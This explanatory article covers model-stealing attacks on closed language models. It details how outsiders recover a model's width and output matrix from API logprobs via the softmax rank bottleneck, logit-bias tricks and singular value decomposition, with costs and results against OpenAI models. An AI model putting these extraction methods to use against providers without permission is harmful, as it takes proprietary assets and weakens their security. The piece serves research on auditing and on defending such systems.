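# Inferring the hidden architecture and internals of language models from API outputs

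## What does a language model's API show, and what does it hide?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's output. The companies don't release the weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and they usually don't disclose its size or design. Models sold this way are called closed models, while models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models.

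Customers of a closed model have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs. The owner has white-box access and can read and alter both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). Since at least 2016, researchers working on "model stealing" have studied how much of what the owner can see an outsider can recover using only a customer's access. That depends heavily on which by-products of the computation the API returns along with the text.

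### From a prompt to a token

Meta's LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from 2023 with published dimensions, is the example here. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size, written v, as 32,000 for LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4.

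The model then turns each token into a vector, which in LLaMA 65B is a list of 8,192 numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, d, also called the hidden dimension or embedding size. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers, 80 in LLaMA 65B, is the model's depth. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector as a running sum, to which every layer adds the outputs of both steps.

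The parameter count is the total number of weights in the model, here about 65 billion. In LLaMA, every token passes through all of them. Many newer models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a small routing component sends each token through only some of the weights. The number of weights each token passes through, called the active parameter count, can be a small fraction of the total. Some methods of estimating size respond to the total count and others to the active count.

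After the last layer and a final rescaling, the model holds one vector, h, at the position where the next token will go. It multiplies h by the output matrix W, which has v rows and d columns:

z = Wh

The result z contains one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. For LLaMA 65B, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million, or 0.4 percent of the model's parameters. All 32,000 logits come from only 8,192 numbers in h, so they cannot vary independently, which lets an outsider measure the width.

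The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model's vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each logprob is the logit minus the same constant, here 2.41, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between their logits. Chlenski and colleagues rely on this equality, which lets a customer who sees two logprobs calculate the exact difference between the two logits, but not the logits themselves.

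Finally, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process. Before the softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often, while lowering it concentrates the distribution on the most likely tokens.

### Levels of access

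An API could return the full vector of logits at each step, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that did, and used this case only to develop their method. In 2023 and early 2024, providers offered a list of the k most likely tokens with their logprobs, and a logit bias option that let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Logit bias was meant for banning or forcing words, but it also lets a customer raise an unlikely token into the top k, read its logprob, and correct for the bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers the full set of logits, up to an additive constant.

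Text alone gives far less information than logprobs. If a token has a probability of 0.01, an API that lists its logprob gives the value in one request. A customer who sees only text has to send the same prompt around 10,000 times and count how often the token appears to estimate its probability to within about a tenth of its value. Counting is impractical for a token with a probability of one in a billion.

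Users can measure response time at every level of API access. A deeper or wider model does more arithmetic to read a prompt, so the delay before the first token partly reflects the model's size, though the network, the hardware and other customers' traffic add noise. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, point out that a provider cannot easily hide response time. Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their analysis.

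| What the customer receives | What one request reveals | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | Open-weight models that the user runs; none of the APIs described below |
| Top-k logprobs, with logit bias | Logprobs of the k likeliest tokens, after a shift that the customer controls | OpenAI documents both options, but support depends on the model |
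| Logprob of the sampled token only | One number for each token of output | Possible on some OpenAI models with reasoning switched off |
| Text only | The tokens drawn | Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 3.X |
| Response time | Seconds of delay | Everywhere, along with any of the above |

OpenAI's general API reference describes more than its best models allow. *Create chat completion* lists logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100, with a warning that support differs by model. *Using GPT-6* requires developers to drop the request for logprobs unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none", which switches off the hidden working that a reasoning model writes before its visible answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra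 and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support it either. The flagship therefore gives no logprobs, though some cheaper models may.

It is less clear whether GPT-6 models support logit bias. OpenAI does not list it among the parameters that developers using GPT-6 must remove, but Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed it as unsupported on the earlier o-series reasoning models. A developer would have to test it to find out whether it works on GPT-6 Luna.

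Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how software written for OpenAI's API behaves when used with Claude, lists logprobs and logit bias as ignored and the response's logprobs field as always empty. From Claude 4.7 onward, Anthropic has also fixed the sampling settings. The API rejects any temperature below 1, caps higher values at 1, and rejects any top-p other than 0.99. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up the given share of the probability, so the rarest tokens, which share the last 1%, should never appear in Claude's text, however many times a customer samples.

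Google added logprobs to its API and then removed them from newer models. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and called the model's reasoning "no longer a black box". Later, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests that had worked the day before now failed on the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug. The answer on Google's forum said that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answer does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13, 2026.

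Some models in the GPT-5 family return logprobs, although Chlenski and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither the Claude nor the GPT-5 family exposes them to users. Their claim about Claude matches Anthropic's documentation. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* ran the same requests against several GPT-5 versions and got logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off, but asking for two or more alternatives per position often produced a server error. The API rejected logprob requests for the original GPT-5 models.

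APIs are revealing less over time, probably in part because of published attacks. Ellis and colleagues designed their method for an API that returns one logprob per token, which they took to be the minimum consistent with modern APIs. The APIs for the flagship models of December 2026 return less than that. Reasoning models also make response times less informative, because the wait before visible text now includes hidden reasoning. OpenAI does report how many hidden tokens a response used, because customers pay for them, and the number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

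### What laboratories withhold, and why

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the standard example of secrecy. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the report contains no "details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", or about the data and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Google used similar words when it withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, its main model at the time.

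*Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026), a lecture at the University of Southern California, gives four reasons companies keep details of their models secret: money, liability, security and safety. The liability comes mostly from training data, as in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. Withholding weights helps security because someone who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt will most raise the probability of a forbidden answer, whereas an outsider has to guess and retry.

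The security argument is strong for hiding weights but much weaker for hiding a number such as the depth, which by itself helps an attacker very little. The best argument for hiding such numbers anyway comes from Carlini and colleagues, who argue that each recovered piece makes the model slightly less of a black box and so may help with a later attack. For the dimensions, though, the commercial reason looks like the main one. Width, depth and parameter count largely determine how much memory a model needs and what it costs to run, as Ellis and colleagues note, so a rival who knew them could estimate the provider's costs and copy its design choices.

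### Who wants to know

Providers worry about competitors inferring a model's internals from its outputs, but customers also have a reason to do this, which is to check that they are getting what they pay for. Finlayson's example is Reflection 70B, which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced in September 2024 as the world's best open model. Three days later, a user of the public API accused its operators of passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and deleting the word "Claude" from the replies. An honest provider may also serve a different model from the one named in the request. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026, it began automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change, but a customer who missed the notice could have detected it only from the outputs. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration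 behind each response, which helped developers notice such changes, but its API reference now marks the field as deprecated.

Auditors, courts and journalists need to tie a claim about a model to the model that produced an output. Security analysts sometimes encounter an unidentified model in use and want to know what it is. Interpretability researchers study how a network produces its answers. Chlenski and colleagues observe that most of the field's tools require access to a model's internals, so outsiders study small open models and hope the findings also apply to the closed ones that people use.

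### Four things to infer

These parties are after different things, and a success with one can easily pass for a success with another.

A language model's architecture is its design and dimensions, including its width, depth, parameter count, and whether it is a mixture of experts. A few numbers can describe much of it, but they are almost no use for predicting the model's behaviour, because a model has the same architecture before training, when it produces gibberish, as it does after.

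Weights are the values that training sets within that design. Recovering all of them would give the outsider a working copy of the model. W alone makes up 0.4 percent of LLaMA 65B's weights and cannot run without the rest.

A model's identity means which model produced an output, and whether it is the same model as last month. A customer can determine this without knowing the model's architecture or weights, but needs something to compare against, such as earlier outputs or a reference copy.

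The computation is how the model gets from prompt to answer, including which information it uses, in what steps, and whether its stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Safety auditors often care about this most, but it is the furthest from anything an API returns. Even the full weights do not show it directly. Anyone can download all 65 billion of LLaMA's parameters, but working out why the model produced one word rather than another would still take substantial research.

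## How can a model's width be read from its outputs?

Outsiders have measured width more exactly than any other part of a closed model's architecture. In March 2024, two groups independently published almost the same method for measuring it. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) tried it on a sixth in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the API options that both groups relied on, so the measurements can no longer be repeated in the same way, but the mathematics behind them still applies to nearly every language model.

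### The softmax bottleneck

Suppose an outsider sends n different prompts to a model and gets back the full logit vector for each. Placed side by side as columns, the vectors form a matrix Q with v rows and n columns. The model produced each column by multiplying W by a hidden vector h, so

Q = WH

where H holds the n hidden vectors and has d rows and n columns. The outsider sees neither W nor H, only their product.

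The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. A product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them. W has d columns, so its rank is at most d. The rank of Q is therefore at most d, however many prompts the outsider sends.

A toy model with four tokens (A, B, C and D) and a width of 2 makes this concrete. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The logits are then

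z₁ = (2, 1, 3, 1)
z₂ = (1, 3, 4, −2)
z₃ = (3, −1, 2, 4)

The outsider, who has only these three lines, tries to write z₃ as a·z₁ + b·z₂. The entries for tokens A and B require 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = −1, so a = 2 and b = −1. With both values fixed, the combination gives 2×3 − 4 = 2 for C and 2×1 + 2 = 4 for D, and both are right. If the model had a width of 3 or more, these last two values would almost certainly have been wrong. The outputs for any fourth or fifth prompt would also be a combination of z₁ and z₂, so the outsider can conclude that the width is 2.

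A real model behaves the same way on a larger scale. Each of the first d prompts adds a new direction, and every later logit vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues state that the rank equals d if the prompts are varied enough for the hidden vectors to span all d dimensions and the d columns of W are linearly independent. If either condition fails, the rank is less than d, but with exact arithmetic and clean data it never exceeds d.

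Before the attack was developed, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) had named the underlying limit on rank in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and treated it as a weakness of language models. They argued that the true log-probabilities of natural language probably vary in far more directions than a model has dimensions. Widths at the time were in the hundreds and vocabularies could reach 100,000, so a model would have to get some probabilities wrong. They proposed averaging several softmax distributions. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the hidden vectors, which removes the limit on rank, so the measurement described here would not work on a model built that way.

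Developers mostly kept the simple design. Godey and Artzi (2026) observe in *Lost in Backpropagation* that current architectures differ in their inner layers but share a single linear map followed by a softmax. They find the bottleneck less harmful to accuracy than Yang and colleagues feared, since even a width of 2 can in principle give the most likely token its correct probability. They see greater harm in training, where the error signal loses 95 to 99 percent of its size passing back through W. If developers redesign the output layer to fix that, they may incidentally hide the width.

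The proof covers one position in the text at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a larger matrix, with a row for each of about 10,000 opening texts and columns for the likely tokens after each of about 10,000 continuations. The paper finds low-rank structure in this matrix too, although the shape of W doesn't guarantee it.

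### Counting directions despite rounding error

Computers store logits with limited precision, and rounding can prevent one logit vector from being an exact linear combination of others. If the last entry of z₃ came back as 4.01 instead of 4, no combination of z₁ and z₂ would equal z₃, and the exact rank would be 3. On a real model, the exact rank would keep rising with every prompt.

Both groups handle this problem with singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors spreads out, starting with the direction of greatest spread. The size of the spread along each direction is its singular value, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the three toy vectors, the singular values are √45 (about 6.71), √30 (about 5.48) and 0. Changing the 4 to 4.01 raises the third to about 0.002, but the second is still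 more than 2,000 times as large, while the first is only 1.2 times the second.

Carlini and colleagues calculate the ratio between each singular value and the next, and take the position of the largest ratio as the width. They demonstrate this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every logit vector added another sizeable singular value, so the width could not yet be identified. Beyond that point, the number of sizeable values stopped growing. An outsider who doesn't know the width in advance can keep adding prompts until this happens. Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the width, to make the drop in singular values easy to see.

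APIs return logprobs instead of logits, though, and this adds a direction. The constant that separates logprobs from logits differs between prompts, and for the toy vectors it is about 3.49, 4.35 and 4.41. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the vectors of logprobs, 2y₁ − y₂ no longer equals y₃ but differs from it by about 1.78 at all four tokens. This equal shift adds the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), so the logprobs have rank 3 although the model's width is 2. In general, logprobs can have a rank of up to d + 1, as Godey and Artzi prove.

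The cure is to subtract from each vector its own average, which removes the constant whatever it was. The toy vectors become

(0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75)
(−0.5, 1.5, 2.5, −3.5)
(1, −3, 0, 2)

and twice the first minus the second again equals the third exactly. The result is the same whether the outsider starts from logits or from logprobs. For a model with a width in the thousands, skipping this step would only add one to the answer, but the other errors in clean data are about that small.

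### Rebuilding logits from a top-5 list

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias of up to 100, which was enough to lift any token into the top five. But the bias also changes the constant subtracted from each logit to get its logprob, because the softmax normalizes over all the logits, including the biased ones.

Comparing each token with a reference token solves this. Let R be the likeliest token for a prompt when the customer applies no bias. The customer adds a bias B to four other tokens and leaves R alone. The top-five list then consists of those four tokens and R. All five logprobs contain the same unknown constant, so subtracting one from another cancels it. If yᵢ and y_R are the logprobs that the API returns for token i and for R, then

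zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign in front of B, apparently by mistake. Finlayson and colleagues derive a version that agrees with the one above.

In an example with invented numbers, a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and the customer adds a bias of 20 to four other tokens.

| Token | Bias | Logprob returned | Difference from "Paris" | Difference minus the bias |
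|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 20 | −0.18 | 8 | −12 |
| seven | 20 | −2.18 | 6 | −14 |
| piano | 20 | −3.18 | 5 | −15 |
| lizard | 20 | −5.18 | 3 | −17 |
| Paris | 0 | −8.18 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the original logits relative to that of "Paris". The value of −17 for "lizard" means that its probability is about 24 million times lower than that of "Paris", which is far too low to measure by sampling text. The most likely token changes from prompt to prompt, so the zero point of the recovered vectors changes as well, but centring removes that difference too.

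Each request yields four new logits, so a full vector takes about v/4 requests, or 25,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000. Measuring the width takes far fewer requests per prompt, because the outsider doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary. In the toy model, the entries for A, B and C are enough to show that z₃ is a combination of the other two vectors. In general, slightly more than d tokens are enough, provided the outsider uses the same ones for every prompt. For a model with a width of 4,096, 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens would take 6.25 million requests, compared with 125 million for the full vocabulary. The number of requests needed to find the width therefore grows roughly with d² and hardly depends on v.

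Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests further by asking for longer answers. They gave one token a bias so large that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a smaller bias that put them on the list without making the model choose them. Each repetition adds a token to the text, creating a new prompt with four more logits to read.

When Carlini and colleagues tested both approaches, the reference-token method worked better than biasing all five tokens. It recovered logits to 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits, at a quarter of a request per logit. Biasing all five tokens can in theory recover five logits per request, because a customer can work out the original values from how much probability remains for the rest of the vocabulary. But that remainder is tiny. In the "Paris" example, the four biased tokens already take up 99.97 percent of the probability, and rounding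 errors in the returned numbers are large compared with what is left. In the test, this method reached only 11.5 bits and needed 0.64 requests per logit, because the researchers had to repeat requests with other biases.

Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different logprobs when they repeated the same request. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with its own rounding errors. A vector pieced together from several copies would not be a true output of any of them, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The difference between those two logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, but it varies from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy that answered. This leaves room for only three new tokens per request, and the outsider has to wait until the same copy answers again. With four copies,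 a full vector would take about 133,000 requests instead of 25,000.

Logits can also be recovered from APIs that return less information, if they accept some form of logit bias. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 removes about 63 percent of its probability and spreads it among the other tokens, so the top token's logprob rises slightly. If the token's probability is 0.01, the rise is about 0.006, and the customer can calculate the probability from the rise. For very rare tokens the change is lost in rounding error, and precision fell to about 6 bits. If the API returns no logprobs at all, the customer can set the temperature to zero and search for the smallest bias that makes the model write a given token. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top one.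 The best version of this search took 3.7 requests per logit.

### The widths measured in 2024

Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open-weight models, whose full logits they could read directly, then applied it to five models through OpenAI's API. The last row of the table comes from Finlayson and colleagues.

| Model | True width | Measured width | Cost of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
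| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | – |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | – |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | – |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | – |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 | $1 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 | $2 |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | correct, but withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | correct, but withheld | $800 |
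| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | unknown | 4,600 to 4,650 | under $1,000 |

For five of the six open models, the measured width was correct or one too low. In a blog post about the work, Carlini and colleagues attribute Pythia's missing dimension to normalisation, the rescaling that a model applies to its hidden vector just before W. One common type, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. Most models that use it then add a learned offset, which can restore the dimension, so a reading of either d or d − 1 is unsurprising.

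The only real error was for GPT-2 Small, and it came from the model rather than the procedure. Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts and found that these also spanned only 757 dimensions. All 768 appeared at higher numerical precision, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the others. The method had measured the number of dimensions the model noticeably uses, which in this small, early model was lower than the number in its design. The larger models did not have this gap.

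An outsider can also work out whether a model normalises with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. RMSNorm, unlike LayerNorm, rescales the hidden vector without first subtracting the average of its entries. Subtracting the average logit vector over all prompts from each logit vector cancels the learned offset. The resulting vectors then span one fewer dimension if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, and not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. They then found it in OpenAI's ada and babbage. They could not test the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted those logprobs for security reasons.

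OpenAI confirmed the widths of all five of its models, so this result is unusually well checked for a closed system. Carlini and colleagues published three of the widths because OpenAI had already deprecated those models, and withheld the two for gpt-3.5-turbo at the company's request. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, cost four times as much to measure as the other, probably in part because the API added about seven tokens of overhead to every request to the chat model.

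### The gpt-3.5-turbo estimate

The only published figure for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore the one from Finlayson and colleagues, and it is much less certain. In February 2024, before OpenAI changed its API on March 3, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096. They reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two, and that faulty outputs could only have raised the measurement, since each one adds its own direction. If 504 of the outputs were corrupt, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

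Faulty data push the count up, but a width of 4,096 would require 504 corrupt outputs, about one in twelve, which is a lot to assume without other evidence. The argument from powers of two is weaker still, because some models have widths that aren't powers of two. The table above includes 1,536 and 1,600, and the intermediate LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Ellis and colleagues, who estimate widths from more restricted APIs, round to multiples of 128 instead, and the only one between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608. A width of 4,608 would explain the measurement without any corrupt outputs, so it seems at least as likely as 4,096. The figures that Carlini and colleagues withheld might not settle the question even if OpenAI released them, because they belong to other versions of the model.

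A provider could also deliberately make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues describe how to do this by adding columns to W after training and feeding them random noise that is too weak to noticeably affect the model's answers but strong enough to look like real dimensions. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way. An outsider cannot reliably tell such padding from a wider model, so trusting a measured width means assuming that the provider has not tampered with the output layer.

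### From width to parameter count

Most people who ask about a model's width really want to know its size. For a dense model, one in which every token passes through all the weights, there is a simple link between the two. The attention step in each layer typically contains about 4d² weights and the feed-forward step about 8d², so the total is roughly

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d²

A common rule of thumb estimates a model's parameter count as 10, instead of 12, times the number of layers times the width squared. For LLaMA 65B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the factor of 10 gives 54 billion parameters and the factor of 12 gives 64 billion. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384 for Llama 3 405B, which gives 338 billion with the factor of 10 and 406 billion with 12. It also lists Llama 3 70B with the same width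 and depth as LLaMA 65B, so width and depth alone can't distinguish those two models by size.

The rank of the logits reveals only the width, so the outsider still has to guess the number of layers. Developers tend to make wider models deeper, with around one layer for every 80 to 130 units of width in the models listed below. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count grows with the cube of the width, so an error in the width becomes a larger percentage error in the parameter count. A model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion parameters by this formula, while one with a width of 4,608 and 36 layers would have about 9.2 billion, over 40 percent more. Some developers also depart from the usual proportion. The open-weight GLM-4.5 has a width of 5,120 and 92 main layers, or one layer for every 56 units of width. Its developers made it narrower and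 deeper than its rivals because they found that deeper models reasoned better (*GLM-4.5*, 2025).

In mixture-of-experts models, width does not indicate total size. A router in each layer selects among feed-forward blocks, called experts, that each take in and return a vector of length d. A developer can therefore add experts without changing the width, the output matrix or the rank of the logits.

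OpenAI's open-weight models are the clearest case of models with the same width but very different sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both have a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088, and both use four experts per token. The smaller has 32 experts per layer and the larger has 128. Measuring width alone would not distinguish them, although the larger has more than five times as many parameters.

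The table below applies the formula, with the factor of 12, to these two models and five others with published designs. The Mixtral figures come from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), and the GLM-5 figures come from its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). Parameter counts are in billions.

| Model | Width | Layers | Formula | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
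| LLaMA 65B (dense) | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 16,384 | 126 | 406 | 405 | 405 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 24 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 20.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 36 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 116.8 |
| Mixtral | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 46.7 |
| GLM-5 | 6,144 | 78 | 35 | 40 | 744 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 38 | 37 | 671 |

For the five mixture-of-experts models, the formula's estimate is within about a factor of two of the active parameter count, usually below it, but it underestimates the total by a factor of 7 to 33. Width also doesn't rank models correctly by total parameters. GLM-5 is narrower than DeepSeek-V3 but has more parameters, and LLaMA 65B is wider than both with less than a tenth as many. *GLM-4.5* lists Kimi K2 with the same width as DeepSeek-V3 but more total parameters (1,043 billion against 671 billion) and fewer active ones (32 billion against 37 billion).

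Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 were about that size. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. The active count also seems less certain than they suggested. Mixtral and GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of GLM-4.5, both have a width of 4,096, but Mixtral has 12.9 billion active parameters out of 46.7 billion, and GLM-4.5-Air has 12 billion out of 106 billion. So even if the guess of 4,096 was right, gpt-3.5-turbo could easily have had twice as many active parameters as they estimated, and its width puts no useful upper limit on the total.

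## How much of the weights can be recovered?

The logits that reveal a model's width also contain most of the information in its output matrix, W. Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix from two OpenAI models for under $20, up to an ambiguity that further requests cannot completely remove. No one has published a way to recover the rest of a production model's weights from there. However, researchers have recovered all the weights of much smaller networks, and in 2026 they extended their methods to small versions of the transformer, the attention-based architecture that nearly all language models use.

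### From Q to the output matrix

To measure the width, an outsider only has to count the sizeable singular values of Q, the table of logits with one column per prompt. But the singular value decomposition also produces three matrices whose product is Q:

Q = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are the perpendicular directions in which the logits vary, Σ holds the singular values, and V describes how much of each direction each prompt's output contains. Once the outsider drops the directions with negligible singular values, UΣ has v rows and d columns, the same shape as W. The columns of V are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so multiplying Q by V cancels Vᵀ. Since Q = WH, where H holds the model's hidden vectors,

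UΣ = QV = WHV = WG

where G is short for HV. The outsider now has W multiplied by a d-by-d matrix G, but cannot calculate G, because it depends on the hidden vectors.

For the toy model in the previous section, with four tokens, a width of 2 and three prompts, the procedure gives these numbers:

| Token | Row of W | Row of UΣ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3.46, 1.41) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1.73, −2.83) |
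| C | (1, 1) | (5.20, −1.41) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1.73, 4.24) |

Every recovered row differs from the true one, but the relations between the rows are the same. In both columns, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is the row for A minus the row for B. Another set of prompts would have produced a different G and therefore different numbers, but the same relations.

### A rotation that leaves every output the same

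Part of this ambiguity would remain even if the outsider could collect every output the model can produce. The toy model's first prompt gave the hidden vector (2, 1) and the logits (2, 1, 3, 1). Suppose its developer turns the internal space by 90 degrees, using the 2-by-2 matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which changes any vector (a, b) into (−b, a). The hidden vector becomes (−1, 2). The developer then undoes the turn in the output matrix by replacing W with WR⁻¹, whose rows are (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The logit for A is now 0×(−1) + 1×2 = 2, and the other three come to 1, 3 and 1, exactly as before. In general,

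(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

so the two versions of the model have different weights and identical outputs.

Carlini and colleagues prove that this works for a whole transformer. Each layer reads the running sum and adds to it, so the developer can rotate whatever a layer adds and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads. The normalisation steps in between depend on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, so models that use it allow only rotations compatible with that step, but there are still infinitely many of them.

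Stretching the internal space, unlike rotating it, would change vector lengths and therefore the outputs. Fitting an ellipsoid to the logits could therefore narrow G down to a rotation in principle, but this takes too much computation for wide models. For LLaMA 65B, an unrestricted G has 67 million unknown entries, and restricting it to a rotation would still leave about half that many unknowns.

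The softmax adds a smaller ambiguity. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Knowledge from outside the API might identify the right rotation. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which restricts it to a limited set of values. Carlini and colleagues point out that of the infinitely many matrices WG, only one should have all its entries in such a set, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the coordinates. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case, though particular cases may be easier.

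### What the recovered matrix is worth

An outsider who has WG knows which combinations of logits the model can produce. In the toy model, for example, the logit for C always equals the logit for A plus the logit for B. The outsider can also take the logits for a new prompt and solve for G⁻¹h, which is the model's final hidden vector in the same unknown coordinates. With these vectors, the outsider can tell whether two prompts lead to the same final state, or whether one state is a mixture of others.

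The outsider doesn't know the model's own coordinates, so they cannot determine any single entry of W or h. The recovered angles between rows can also be wrong. The true rows for A and B are at right angles, but the recovered ones are about 81 degrees apart. This could mislead an interpretability researcher who treats a small angle between two tokens as a sign of similar meaning, at least until someone narrows G to a rotation, which preserves angles.

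To check the accuracy of the recovered matrix, Carlini and colleagues calculated the G that best aligned it with the true one and measured the remaining error. An attacker could not do this, because it requires the true weights. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.00008 for the four Pythia and LLaMA models, 0.0004 for GPT-2 Small and 0.0006 for GPT-2 XL. Randomly initialised weights would have been off by about 0.02.

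The errors for OpenAI's ada and babbage were 0.0005 and 0.0007, and the attacks cost $4 and $12. The researchers estimated that the attack would cost about $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and about $8,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. Both estimates are ten times what they had paid to find the widths, because recovering W requires logits for the whole vocabulary. They did not carry out these two attacks, to keep the weights secure.

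W is a small part of any large model. In LLaMA 65B, it holds 0.4 percent of the parameters, but the outsider learns only about 0.3 percent because the entries of G are unknown. In LLaMA 7B, W has 131 million entries, about 2 percent of the total. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a much larger vocabulary, so their output matrix has 579 million entries, which is 2.8 percent of the smaller model and 0.5 percent of the larger. In a dense model, W's share is roughly v / (12 × layers × d), so it shrinks as models get wider and deeper.

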